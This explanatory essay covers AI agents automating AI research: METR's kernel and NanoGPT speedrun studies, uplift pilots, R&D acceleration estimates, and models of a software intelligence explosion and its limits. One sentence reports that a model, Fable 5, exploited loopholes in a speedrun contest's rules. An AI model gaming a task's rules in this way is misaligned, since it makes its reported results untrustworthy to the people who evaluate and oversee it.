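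METR tested AI-written kernels more broadly in 2025. *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, an online summary, reports that its agent, using OpenAI's o3-mini, made code run 1.81 times as fast on average at a cost of about $20 per task. A developer would recover that cost by running the code for at least 27 hours on an H100. Frontier runs take millions of chip-hours, but their main kernels are already highly tuned, so an agent has less room to improve them.

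METR's July 2026 study used the NanoGPT speedrun, which people had already worked on heavily. It introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human experts achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the experts only below that budget. The comparison uses METR's rough estimate that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs $2,500 of human labour.

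METR gave agents 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each over five days, starting from the record of March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up when METR repeated the tests. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could find a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

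The competition's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a piece of systems engineering in which GPT-5.5 timed each training step, found that the code feeding data to the chips was slow, and rewrote it for a gain of 0.4%.

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of most agents' costs. METR attributes this partly to its own set-up, which kept all 32 chips available throughout, and thinks a cheaper set-up would not have changed the horizons much.

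### From 2025 to November 2026

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had already made in the speedrun. The agents struggled even with detailed hints. About a year later, METR's agents were finding small improvements of their own.

The July results were soon out of date too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists stronger models that the study left out, including Anthropic's Fable 5. In a similar contest to train a small image classifier, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule. Fable's best solution also fused parts of the optimiser and cut the delay in launching kernels, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules.

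In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, working with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measured people working with AI, while the July study measured agents alone, so their results can't be combined into a single trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also from METR, reports that the best public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier time-horizon data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%,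 although the horizons themselves shifted a lot.

Models are weaker where quality is hard to score. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Owen's preliminary answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is no.

Effects inside companies are harder for outsiders to check. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October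 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Some engineering is slow or expensive to test. METR points out that developers may learn whether a pretraining method works at the frontier only after spending millions of dollars. Rankings of 4-bit training recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and some loss spikes appear only late in a run. Recovery from failures on 100,000 chips has to be tested on roughly that many chips. AI is therefore likely to take over writing kernels and serving code well before it takes over keeping very large training runs going.

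### The software intelligence explosion

Once AI systems can do all of AI research, better software would let the same chips run more of them, or smarter ones, and these would improve the software faster still. People call this possible feedback loop a software intelligence explosion. Whether it speeds up depends on the returns to software research, r:

compute efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

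If doubling all the research effort so far doubles efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the time for each doubling, in months, if the first takes a year:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
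| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Above 1, new researchers arrive faster than new ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates. Below 1, the loop fizzles out.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that many of them assume efficiency grows 3× a year. Ho's guess is 10×, which would roughly double r, since the logarithm of 10 is about twice that of 3. But the estimates also attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs. According to Forethought, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, but would have doubled every 13 months if training compute had stayed fixed. Correcting for this would nearly halve r. The two corrections almost cancel, but both are too imprecise for that to mean much.

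Ho still considers an explosion possible, but less likely than before, because fast software progress may need ever larger training runs. Forethought sees arguments in both directions. Past progress with fixed compute looks slower than people thought, which counts against an explosion. But much larger runs might allow improvements that nobody can find today, in which case past progress would be a poor guide.

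### Dividing the work

Even with a high r, a million AI researchers might not work a million times as fast as one. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doing the same research twice is mostly worthless. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine the results. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

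Trammell therefore adds a second limit, which he calls parallelisation technology. It includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual conclusion holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it only grows exponentially, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

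Part of the problem is that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side but don't shorten any of them. This affects some engineering much more than the rest. A thousand agents can test a thousand versions of a kernel in minutes, but they would still have to wait three weeks to see a fault that shows up after three weeks of training.

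Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. The result might be too optimistic for frontier training, since a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argues that AI progress needs improvements in many components, including computation and storage, and that any one that is hard to speed up can hold back the rest.

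### If most of the gains are engineering

People who expect slower progress would then expect the feedback loop to reach a limit. Even with an r of 2 and the generous 80-fold allowance above, efficiency could double only about six times before reaching the chips' maximum. Progress would then slow to the pace at which companies can buy chips and make bigger clusters work. A halt in chip purchases would slow it even more, because much of the engineers' contribution comes from making added chips usable.

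People who expect faster progress would point out that agents are learning engineering sooner than other parts of AI research. Agents that improve serving code would directly speed up further research, since doubling the speed of text generation doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Agents could also take over the maintenance work that grows with the cluster, and AI could help design new chips, which would raise the limit that hardware sets on performance.

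Both could be right about different years, with a burst of easy gains followed by a slowdown. Utilisation data would help distinguish them. If engineering is the main source of progress, utilisation in large runs should climb from the published 30–55% towards 80% as agents take over the work, and progress should slow as it nears that level. If capabilities keep accelerating after that on the same chips, most of the gains must be coming from sources other than engineering.
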